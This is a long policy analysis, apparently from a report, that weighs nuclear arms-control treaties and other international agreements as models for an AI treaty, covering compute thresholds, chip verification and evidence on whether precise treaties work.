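A limit could be set at 10^25 FLOP, the figure the European Union's AI Act uses to identify the most powerful general-purpose models. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years a developer can match the capability of a model trained at that limit with 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If it improves sixfold a year, the developer needs only 10^25 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

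These numbers are easier to understand as a count of chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations (FLOP) over 90 days. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

| Case | Compute for the same capability | H100 chips for a 90-day run |
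|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 |
| Three years later, threefold gain a year | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | about 120 |
| Three years later, sixfold gain a year | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | about 15 |

Estimates of the actual rate of improvement vary widely. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so threefold is close to the central estimate and sixfold is slightly above the range. Even at the slowest rate in that range, matching the performance of the 10^25 FLOP run would take only about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years.

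Several authors reply that a treaty can change its threshold. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests updating it so that it keeps covering high-risk development as algorithms improve. A LessWrong post, *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, notes that many treaties have procedures for routine updates. On this view, states need a shared goal before they negotiate but can settle the exact limits later. A reader who replied to DAL's essay was willing to pick an arbitrary cap.

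Nuclear history partly supports them. The 8-kilogram benchmark is an accounting convention, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. But that benchmark has not had to fall by a factor of 27 every three years. Negotiators can set a compute limit and lower it on schedule, but each reduction means inspectors must watch smaller groups of chips.

The history of the bomb also shows that technology does not always spread as it gets cheaper. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, McNamara's study expected the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons to fall by a factor of two to five, yet states that could afford a bomb often decided against one. The cost of AI, though, might fall that much in about a year, and restraint would depend on far more people than a few dozen governments. DAL expects that a handful of engineers with consumer hardware will eventually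 be able to build dangerous systems, and that no treaty could control them. The reader who replied accepts that time is limited but defends a treaty as a way to gain some. If a compute limit can only delay dangerous systems, its drafters have to say what states should accomplish before it stops working.

### Profit and the temptation to cheat

Hardly anyone outside a government has a reason to build a nuclear weapon. DAL argues that advanced AI is closer to illegal drugs, which people smuggle even into prisons because there is always a buyer. A ban on advanced AI would also face domestic opposition because many companies and investors expect to become very rich from the technology, whereas few businesses would have lost much from a ban on nuclear weapons.

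The reader who replied to DAL doubted that profit alone would be a large incentive to break a treaty, because if developing such a system were illegal, its owner would have to keep every economic use of it secret. This is a good argument for products that need millions of customers, but a weaker one for uses inside one organisation, such as financial trading or weapons research, where the owner could benefit without telling anyone what produced the results.

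DAL's most original argument is that a stricter limit can give countries more to gain from cheating. Suppose that two countries may keep 1,000 warheads each, and one secretly builds 1,800. It gains little, because its rival can still retaliate. Now suppose that the limit is zero and one country secretly builds 800. It becomes the world's only nuclear power and might be able to dominate everyone else. The gain from cheating is greatest when every other country complies. DAL uses this to explain why American and Russian treaties have set fairly high limits, and why complete disarmament has failed.

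The NPT left five arsenals in place, so a state that cheated could not become the only nuclear power. North Korea's weapons protect it from invasion and, in DAL's view, do little more. Under a ban on superintelligence, no other state would have one to counter a cheater's. The ban would also have to work better than the NPT, because nine nuclear states may be tolerable but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be a disaster.

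In the reply to DAL, the reader admitted that this was a real difficulty but offered a partial answer, which is that all the great powers want to survive. Whoever secretly builds a superintelligence they cannot control gains nothing and may die with everyone else. This removes the reason to cheat only for governments that believe superintelligence is uncontrollable. A government that trusts its own engineers to control it still has a strong incentive to cheat.

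The zero argument counts against strict prohibitions in general, including a dedicated AI convention that bans superintelligence. It is weaker against plans such as Chips for Peace, which would let the leading states keep frontier systems while restricting newcomers. Those plans would reduce the reward for cheating by preserving an inequality that the excluded states have reason to resent.

### Companies as developers

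Klyman and Piliero report that firms around the world produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. They expect heavy investment in AI to make companies look for loopholes in any controls, and they accuse Nvidia of repeatedly circumventing American rules on chip exports. DAL argues that nuclear inspectors have to worry about perhaps two dozen states, while anyone with a data centre and a few hundred good engineers might be able to develop dangerous AI.

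This difference probably matters less for treaty design than it seems to, because a treaty binds states and states can bind companies through national law. IAEA inspectors already visit privately owned reactors under agreements with the host governments. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model because it makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar clause for AI would give governments a reason to license and supervise developers. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will become closely involved in the largest AI projects anyway.

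A government can enforce such a law only against developers it knows about. Identifying them is manageable while a frontier model needs thousands of chips in large buildings, but it becomes harder as the compute required falls.

### Counting chips and checking their use

Afina and Lewis base much of their case on the role of physical evidence in nuclear inspections. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium produce distinctive signatures, so inspectors can expose a secret programme from tiny traces. They conclude that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI, which is mostly software. Their conclusion is too broad, because inspectors can count the chips that AI runs on.

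A chip register could apply the IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material to the chips in a data centre's racks. Chips would in one way be easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. A careful count avoids the measurement error that amounts to kilograms of plutonium at a large plant.

However, inspectors learn less from a correct count of chips than from a correct count of plutonium, because plutonium under an intact seal is not in a bomb. A chip can do permitted work one week and be used in a forbidden training run the next without leaving its rack. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to check both where the chips are and what they are used for.

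Inspectors could start on the first task now. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready to use, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as somewhat less intrusive. It also considers a new test in which an owner must send back selected chips at short notice, which would be difficult if the owner had sold them or moved them abroad.

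Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and the length of the delays would show roughly where it was. It would prove its identity with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states can rely on this method.

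The second task, checking how chips are used, begins with a log. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which adds up to 7.2 million chip-hours. If its operator can document 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 could supply about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That gap would have to recur every month for almost three years to hide one forbidden run under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but a single month's gap could hide six under a limit of 4.6 × 10^22. Records must therefore improve as the limit falls, even where inspectors know about every chip.

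Inspectors would also need a way to test whether the log is true. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. This would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes instead that inspectors record timestamped digital fingerprints of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. If they later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs matched those fingerprints. The method would not detect computers that the operator had never declared.

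Other designs attach a secure processor to each chip to enforce agreed rules. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also found that the vast majority of methods they reviewed needed years of research, though physical access could often substitute for the missing technology.

Verifying that chips have been shut down is simpler than monitoring what they do. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher compares decommissioning a data centre to decommissioning nuclear weapons under the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on declared chips to still work under a lower compute limit, though at greater expense, because inspectors could cut the power to a whole site if other checks left them in doubt.

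### What inspectors would miss

Undeclared chips are a harder problem than declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten write that any treaty that relies on controlling hardware must stop misuse of monitored chips, track new chips and find hidden ones. The eight detailed proposals they reviewed focus mostly on monitored chips. They argue that as dangerous systems need less compute, finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to fail.

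Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch knew the locations of far fewer chips, since the data centres it had located held only 15 per cent of the total. It was looking only for large sites and using public sources, so a treaty organisation with access to company records should do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

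Satellites would help find the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the rates assumed above, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations. A site near this detection threshold could therefore exceed a limit of 10^25 operations today.

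A developer could also split a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might work together this way, and that a state trying to hide its training would likely do this. They would therefore put more effort into tracking chips through the supply chain than into looking for secret buildings. If the tracking were complete, inspectors would only have to find chips that existed before the treaty began. Chips sold before then could still be outside the system, as could powerful consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

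Nuclear safeguards once had the same weakness, as Iraq's secret programme showed. The broader inspection powers that followed, along with tips from national intelligence agencies, could help with AI too. But a few racks of servers in an ordinary building are harder to find than an enrichment plant.

### What inspectors would expose

Inspecting a data centre could expose secrets that a visit to a civilian reactor rarely would. DAL gives the example of Chinese inspectors asking to see the US National Security Agency's data centre in Utah. The agency would be very unlikely to let them confirm that it was spying on China's military rather than training a forbidden model. Commercial data centres also hold company secrets, which the United States already accuses China of stealing.

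Inspectors can fail by asking for too little or too much. DAL contrasts the deferential inspections that missed Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s with the demands of the 1990s, which Saddam Hussein resisted although he no longer had an active programme. In reply, the reader suggests that international inspectors would reduce the mistrust between rivals, and also suggests developing cryptographic methods to show that no forbidden training is taking place while revealing little else. Both aims are sensible, but the second depends on technology that is still immature.

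Baker is more optimistic, based on three kinds of nuclear agreement: nonproliferation treaties, American arms limits with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and test bans. The strongest widely used verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors missed serious violations. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States that disclosed this much might also accept some inspection of data centres. Baker also roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large-scale AI development would be no higher than what states accepted for nuclear nonproliferation.

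Baker concludes from this that states could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to levels that they managed in nuclear arms control. Researchers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early, with the powers to expand it later. Baker considers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and his cost estimate assumes that ordinary chips do not provide a loophole. He notes that governments may not accept verification as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons, since they have treated AI security as a lower priority.

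The nuclear record calls for some caution because the strongest systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, and nobody can count the ones they may have missed. Work since 2023 suggests that Baker's preparations are incomplete, especially for hidden chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes starting with tests of inspection methods on existing export controls. Governments would then learn which methods work before a treaty depended on them.

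A dedicated AI convention that limited compute would have the same gaps in detection as a treaty modeled on the NPT. However, its drafters would be freer to regulate how people use chips as well as who holds them.

### Lessons that do not require copying

Hatz reviewed 43 works to test critics' usual assumption that the nuclear analogy is meant to provide a template. Her central finding is that many of the works used the comparison in ways that do not depend on a close resemblance, though some did propose copying institutions.

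The nuclear analogy can supply concepts that don't depend on chips resembling uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter a rival from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its project. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, investment in safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

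The failures in nuclear history are also instructive. Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and found that Soviet spies penetrated it despite exceptional security. He concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead at the end. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning, but governments did seriously discuss international control, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to raise.

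Cooperation on safety is a more practical example. Klyman and Piliero describe how the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology behind permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure. An equivalent for AI would be a safety tool that a government wanted its competitors to have. Ding, another author in Hatz's review, cautions that rivals need considerable trust to share more complex safety technology, because sharing it may also reveal sensitive information. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* draws broader lessons about the stigma against dangerous weapons, the influence of expert communities and the value of reciprocal restraint.

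Hatz excluded articles that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and those that made no recommendations for AI. The remaining authors had already found nuclear history worth studying, so it is not surprising that they found uses for it. Her review therefore can't be used to estimate how often the analogy misleads people, and some of the authors she reviewed acknowledge that a single historical case is a weak basis for prediction. The review does show the limits of Afina and Lewis's physical objection. The differences between chips and plutonium are a reason not to copy IAEA safeguards unchanged, but they have little bearing on whether a rival would accept a plan that locks in another country's lead.

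## Does international law work better when it is written for a specific problem?

The case for a dedicated AI convention assumes that international law works better when states write it for a specific problem. "Specific" can mean that a treaty has a narrow subject, such as cluster bombs, or that its duties are worded precisely enough for an outsider to tell fairly easily whether a state has broken them. The Biological Weapons Convention has a narrow subject but mostly imprecise duties, whereas world trade law covers much of the economy and sets duties as exact as the maximum tariff on a single product.

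"Works better" is also ambiguous, because states can agree on a text quickly and obey it fully without reducing the problem it addresses.

### Fitting the terms to the problem

The theory behind the premise comes from political science. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal tried to explain why international institutions differ so much. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to advance their own interests, so the designs should vary with the problems states face. They look at five features: who may join, how many issues the institution covers, how much work a central body does, how members make decisions, and how easily the rules can change.

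Some problems need very little design. Countries that adopt a common technical standard usually gain nothing by departing from it, so a simple agreement is enough. Other agreements tempt their members to cheat. Koremenos and colleagues measure the temptation by how much states must value the future before cooperation can last. In a textbook version, two states cooperate until one of them cheats, and then never cooperate again. Keeping the agreement pays if

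δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

Here R is what a state earns in each period of cooperation, P is what it earns in each period after cooperation collapses, and T is what it earns in the one period when it cheats. The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff in the next period is worth to the state today, on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is 3, P is 1 and T is 4, δ must be at least one third. If T is 9 instead, δ must be at least 0.75. When states are strongly tempted to cheat, an agreement therefore needs very patient members, or terms that change the payoffs, such as sanctions.

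From arguments like this one, Koremenos and colleagues derive sixteen predictions, which the table condenses.

| Problem | Example | Terms the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| States prefer different versions of the deal | Canada and the United States dividing a salmon catch | More members, more issues, more flexibility |
| States are tempted to cheat | Arms limits when a first strike could paralyse the other side | Fewer members, more issues, a stronger central body |
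| Many states take part, or very unequal ones | Enforcement of UN Security Council resolutions | More issues, a stronger central body, less flexibility, and extra control for the largest contributors |
| States cannot see what others are doing | Secret work on chemical or biological weapons | A central body that gathers information |
| States do not know what will happen | A dispute over islands that may or may not have oil | Pooled research, vetoes, more flexibility |
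| States do not know what others want | A neighbour that may be arming for defence or for conquest | Demanding conditions for entry |

Some of the predictions conflict. Membership should be small when states are strongly tempted to cheat, but large when they disagree over who gains most. Koremenos and colleagues suggest that states with both problems could restrict membership to deal with cheating and add more issues to settle the disagreement.

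They call the predictions "conjectures" and concede that many attempts at design fail because states misread their situation. The theory predicts which terms purposeful states would choose. Only the record of actual treaties can show whether those terms solve the problem.

### Narrow bargains and wide ones

Taylor Dalton applies this theory to AI in *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (UC Davis Journal of International Law and Policy, 2026). Dalton compares AI with earlier technologies to identify the kinds of cooperation and coordination problems it creates, then asks which of them international institutions could or should solve. Dalton therefore argues for targeted regimes, which may make agreement easier because they leave countries less to bargain over. Dalton considers armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, the area most ready for international rules.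 In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang reaches a similar conclusion about AI weapons from the history of arms control. Chang argues that geopolitics hinders comprehensive regulation, but that governments could make progress through targeted prohibitions and non-binding measures.

Rational design theory only partly supports this argument. Koremenos and colleagues agree that each added issue makes bargaining more difficult and gives some state another chance to hold up the deal. Failure on one issue may also cause the others to fail. However, Koremenos and colleagues predict that states will add issues when a problem is hard, because a wider agreement lets them trade concessions across issues.

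For example, suppose one rule would bring country A a gain of 6 and country B a loss of 2, while a second rule would do the reverse. If diplomats negotiate the rules separately, each country rejects the rule that would hurt it. If they negotiate both together, each country gains 4 overall.

The NPT's offer of peaceful nuclear technology is a trade of this kind. Linking issues can also discourage cheating. Koremenos and colleagues imagine the United States resisting domestic pressure for a tariff on European wine because Europe could retaliate against American beef. They also describe how the countries that generate most patents, and so had the most at stake, moved intellectual property from a specialised UN agency to the much broader World Trade Organization (WTO), which had better means of enforcement.

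A narrow treaty should therefore work best when states already want roughly the same thing. Talks on autonomous weapons, Dalton's own example, are stuck even though the subject is narrow.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The history of chemical and biological weapons treaties is a good test of Dalton's claim about easier agreement. Diplomats long treated the two kinds of weapon as one subject, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of both in war. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, because a ban on chemical weapons looked harder to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Narrowing the subject brought agreement on biological weapons about two decades sooner.

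But this quickly negotiated treaty was weak. Its central article bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The treaty lists no agents, sets no quantities and creates no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can use its veto. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention, ratified it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

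The Chemical Weapons Convention is far more precise. An annex sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them:

- Schedule 1 contains sarin, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
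- Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks as well as of mustard gas. A plant that handles more than one tonne of it a year must declare this.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics. The threshold for declaring these is 30 tonnes.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and have verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. But the convention's record has serious flaws. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons.

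The chemical treaty has clearly achieved more, but its precise wording is only one of several possible reasons. States wrote precise rules for the weapons that were easier to inspect. Biological agents reproduce, so a state can grow a large stock from a small sample, and measuring its current stock reveals little about what it could have a month later. A schedule of quantities would therefore have helped inspectors much less than it did for chemical weapons. The politics also differed. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and its military saw little use for them, so it could accept a treaty without inspections. The chemical negotiations ended just after the Cold War, with help from a chemical industry that wanted workable rules. When negotiators tried to add inspections to the biological treaty, the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it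 would expose business secrets without catching cheats.

### Ozone and the list of named substances

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of specific rules working. It protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and it initially covered only eight substances: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. According to Earth.org's *Lessons for COP30*, the protocol has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, while treaties on greenhouse gases and biodiversity have been weak, partly because they lack clarity.

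Each substance on the Montreal list has a number for its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the harm done by a kilogram of it with that done by a kilogram of CFC-11. A country's consumption of a group of substances is

Consumption = sum of [(production + imports − exports) × ozone-depleting potential]

Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with an ozone-depleting potential of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8. Its baseline would be 140. A 50 per cent cut would lower its limit to 70, which would allow 70 tonnes of CFC-11, 87.5 tonnes of CFC-113 or a mixture of the two. The rule sets an exact limit on the total harm and lets each country find the cheapest way to meet it.

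The Montreal Protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of ozone damage grew and substitutes appeared, the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because the protocol lets them tighten the schedule for a substance already on the list through an adjustment, which needs no ratification. The parties try to reach consensus on an adjustment, but a qualified majority can decide. The new schedule then binds every party six months after formal notice. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

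Naming the substances also let scientists detect a violation by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising, although no country was supposed to be making it. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

The ozone problem was unusually well suited to a treaty written for a specific problem. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Koremenos and colleagues point out that states may have chosen some of the ozone rules partly because those rules were easy to monitor. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also set precise duties, with numerical limits on a list of greenhouse gases. But fossil fuels had no cheap substitute, the United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew, and world emissions kept rising.

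Similarly, an exact definition did not bring the states with the largest arsenals into the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The convention defines the banned weapon in great detail, even setting a minimum weight for the explosive submunitions in certain weapons it exempts. Uppsala University (2026) counts 111 member states, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons. The treaty may still be worthwhile, as the Uppsala article argues, because it made using cluster munitions more damaging to a state's reputation.

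### What 224 studies found

It is easy to pick individual treaties that support a particular conclusion. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to avoid this by collecting every quantitative evaluation they could find of treaties among more than two countries. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that met their criteria. Of these, 82 had enough detail to combine statistically, and they provided 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

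The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, so the team put them on a common scale:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error expresses how uncertain an estimate is. If a study finds that a treaty cut a pollutant by 4 per cent, with a standard error of 2, Z is 4 divided by 2, or 2, just enough to count as statistically significant by the usual convention. A study with more data might find the same 4 per cent cut with a standard error of 1, and Z would be 4. A high Z can therefore come from a lot of data as well as from a large effect, so the results are better evidence of whether treaties had an effect than of how large it was.

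Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant benefit in the other five fields, which were the environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, maritime matters and security. Some results were the opposite of what the treaties intended. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face little punishment for ignoring them. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief on the study, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may not have studied many treaties rigorously enough to find a benefit. The method also works poorly for treaties that almost every state has joined, such as the chemical weapons and ozone treaties, because few non-members remain for comparison.

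The team then compared four ways of holding states to account in fields other than trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. He adds that treaties seemed to have more effect when fewer countries negotiated them, especially fewer than about five. One possible reason is that seeking consensus among many governments weakens the text.

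Treaties also appeared to have larger effects when researchers measured from signing instead of from ratification or entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues take this as a sign that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. Alternatively, governments may tend to sign when they have already decided to change.

None of this measures specificity. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the project's published plan, lists the comparisons the team planned to make, including policy field, enforcement and number of parties, but not the precision of the text. The success of trade treaties fits the idea that precise duties help, because tariff schedules are very precise, but not the idea that narrow subjects help, because the main trade agreements cover a huge range of goods. Trade treaties also give exporters in every member country a reason to demand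 compliance, which may matter more than the treaties' wording.

Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen had earlier proposed three conditions for effective health treaties: incentives for those who must act, institutions that promote compliance, and interest groups with the means to press for it. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* uses these conditions to explain why a voluntary code on hiring foreign health workers had changed so little. Four years after the code was adopted, most of the people interviewed in four rich countries reported no significant change in policy because of it. The code had a narrow subject, which is not one of the three conditions.

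### Did precision help, or was the problem easy?

States may write precise treaties mainly when they expect to have no trouble keeping them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) developed this objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to scholars who had noticed that states usually obey their treaties, even without much enforcement. Downs and colleagues agreed, but argued that states often comply because the treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. Treaties that require bigger changes create a larger temptation to cheat and therefore need more enforcement.

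The Kyoto Protocol required Russia to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. They had already fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia could meet this exact, binding target without doing anything.

This kind of selection could explain all of the apparent benefit of precision. Suppose there are ten easy problems and ten hard ones, and treaties succeed 90 per cent of the time on the easy problems and 10 per cent on the hard ones, whatever their wording. States write precise treaties for eight of the easy problems and two of the hard ones, and vague treaties for the rest.

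| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise treaties | 8 | 2 | 7.4 out of 10 |
| Vague treaties | 2 | 8 | 2.6 out of 10 |

Precise treaties would seem to work almost three times as well, although in this example the wording has no effect at all.

One reply is that treaties can attract states that are already willing to comply and also change what those states do. A state may join the NPT because it does not want a bomb, for instance, and then find that inspections make it harder to change its mind. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), by Simmons and Hopkins, defends this view in a dispute about an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments abroad. A critic, von Stein, had argued that the states that accepted the rule already differed from those that did not. Simmons and Hopkins agree that such selection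 is a real problem but argue that it explains little of the difference between their results and hers.

This reply shows that Downs and colleagues haven't proved treaties useless, but it doesn't show that precise treaties constrain states more than vague ones. Testing that would require comparing precise and vague rules on equally difficult problems. The chemical and biological weapons treaties are about the closest arms control comes to such a comparison, but the problems they addressed were not equally difficult.

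### Keeping precise rules up to date

Precise rules go out of date. For example, a fixed limit on training compute would need revising as algorithms improve. Treaty drafters usually handle this by putting the general duties in the main text and the numbers and lists in a technical annex that members can amend quickly.

The speed of existing procedures varies widely. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a proposed change to the schedules backed by the OPCW's Executive Council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the full membership decides. The procedure had its first real use after the March 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the schedules. The members added Novichok agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 27 months after the attack.

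New protocols are slower because each state has to ratify them. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* gives the example of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, whose members adopted a protocol on smuggling in 2012. The protocol entered into force in 2018. The NPT is even harder to change, and its parties have never amended it. A majority of all the parties must approve an amendment, and then a majority must ratify it. Both majorities must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

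Quick amendment is therefore possible, but states have to give up some control to get it. Rational design theory suggests they will be reluctant to do so for AI. Koremenos and colleagues predict that states unsure about the future will want rules that can change, but also vetoes over changes they oppose. They also expect flexibility to decline as membership grows, because renegotiating becomes harder. Large groups may instead set up a central body with power to adjust the terms.

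The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to let a majority adjust limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, although in practice they have always reached consensus. Industry was learning to replace those chemicals. A government that sees frontier AI as a source of military and economic power would give up much more by letting other states vote to lower its limit.

### Cases nobody foresaw

A precise rule can also miss things its drafters never thought of. When the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, manufacturers switched in part to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties did not agree to add HFCs to the protocol's list of controlled substances until 2016. A list can encourage this kind of switch because it shows companies which products remain legal.

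General rules deal with unforeseen developments better than specific ones do. The Biological Weapons Convention covers any agent without a peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to organisms that nobody could have built in 1972. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention, along with a Security Council resolution, already provides a legal foundation for requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. States would only have to clarify that the duty includes screening, but the article expects them to have difficulty agreeing even on that. Companies still have no common instructions about what to check.

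The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with lists of specific chemicals, called schedules. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and the type and quantity fit that use. The schedules only determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Novichok agents were therefore illegal as weapons before they appeared on any schedule. Chlorine is still not on a schedule because it is widely used to treat drinking water, but the ban covered it when Syrian forces dropped it from helicopters.

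An AI treaty could use the same structure. A general clause might forbid developing systems for certain purposes or without certain precautions, and an annex might set out the compute thresholds and chip counts that inspectors would check. The general clause would be harder to enforce than the annex, but a developer could not escape it by staying just below a threshold.

### Whether specificity itself helps

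There is better evidence for making a treaty's duties precise than for narrowing its subject. A treaty body must establish that a breach occurred before it can fairly punish it, and precise duties make that easier. Precision therefore plausibly helps enforcement, the only design choice that Hoffman and colleagues found promising outside trade and finance. But precision does not make states willing to enforce a treaty or persuade the states that matter to join, and these cases don't show how much it would achieve alone. A narrow subject can make agreement quicker, as it did for biological weapons, but it also removes the chance to trade concessions on other issues, which might have persuaded states to accept something stronger.

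It is therefore safer to say that treaties work better when their terms fit the problem. Such a treaty may be broad if states need to trade concessions across issues, and it may include general clauses alongside lists of specific items.

The NPT was written for one specific problem, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. The better its terms fit nuclear weapons, the less reason there is to expect them to fit AI. This is a reason not to copy the treaty for AI, even if it works well for nuclear weapons.

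## Is AI one problem that a single convention can cover?

If a treaty's terms should fit its problem, "AI" may be the wrong subject for a single treaty. Autonomous weapons, biased hiring software, automated cyberattacks and systems that escape human control all involve AI, but governments would have to cooperate in quite different ways on each.

### Different harms call for different terms

In 1982, the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished coordination problems, in which states only need a common standard, from collaboration problems, in which they are tempted to cheat. Choosing methods for testing AI models is mostly a coordination problem. If Britain and Japan use the same method to measure a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, each can rely on the other's results. They need a technical committee and a way to update the method, but hardly any enforcement.

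Limiting frontier AI training and limiting autonomous weapons are both collaboration problems, because each leading state could gain by breaking the limits while the others comply. Treaties that set such limits need inspections and penalties, and a state will usually want to drop its own restraint if a rival cheats.

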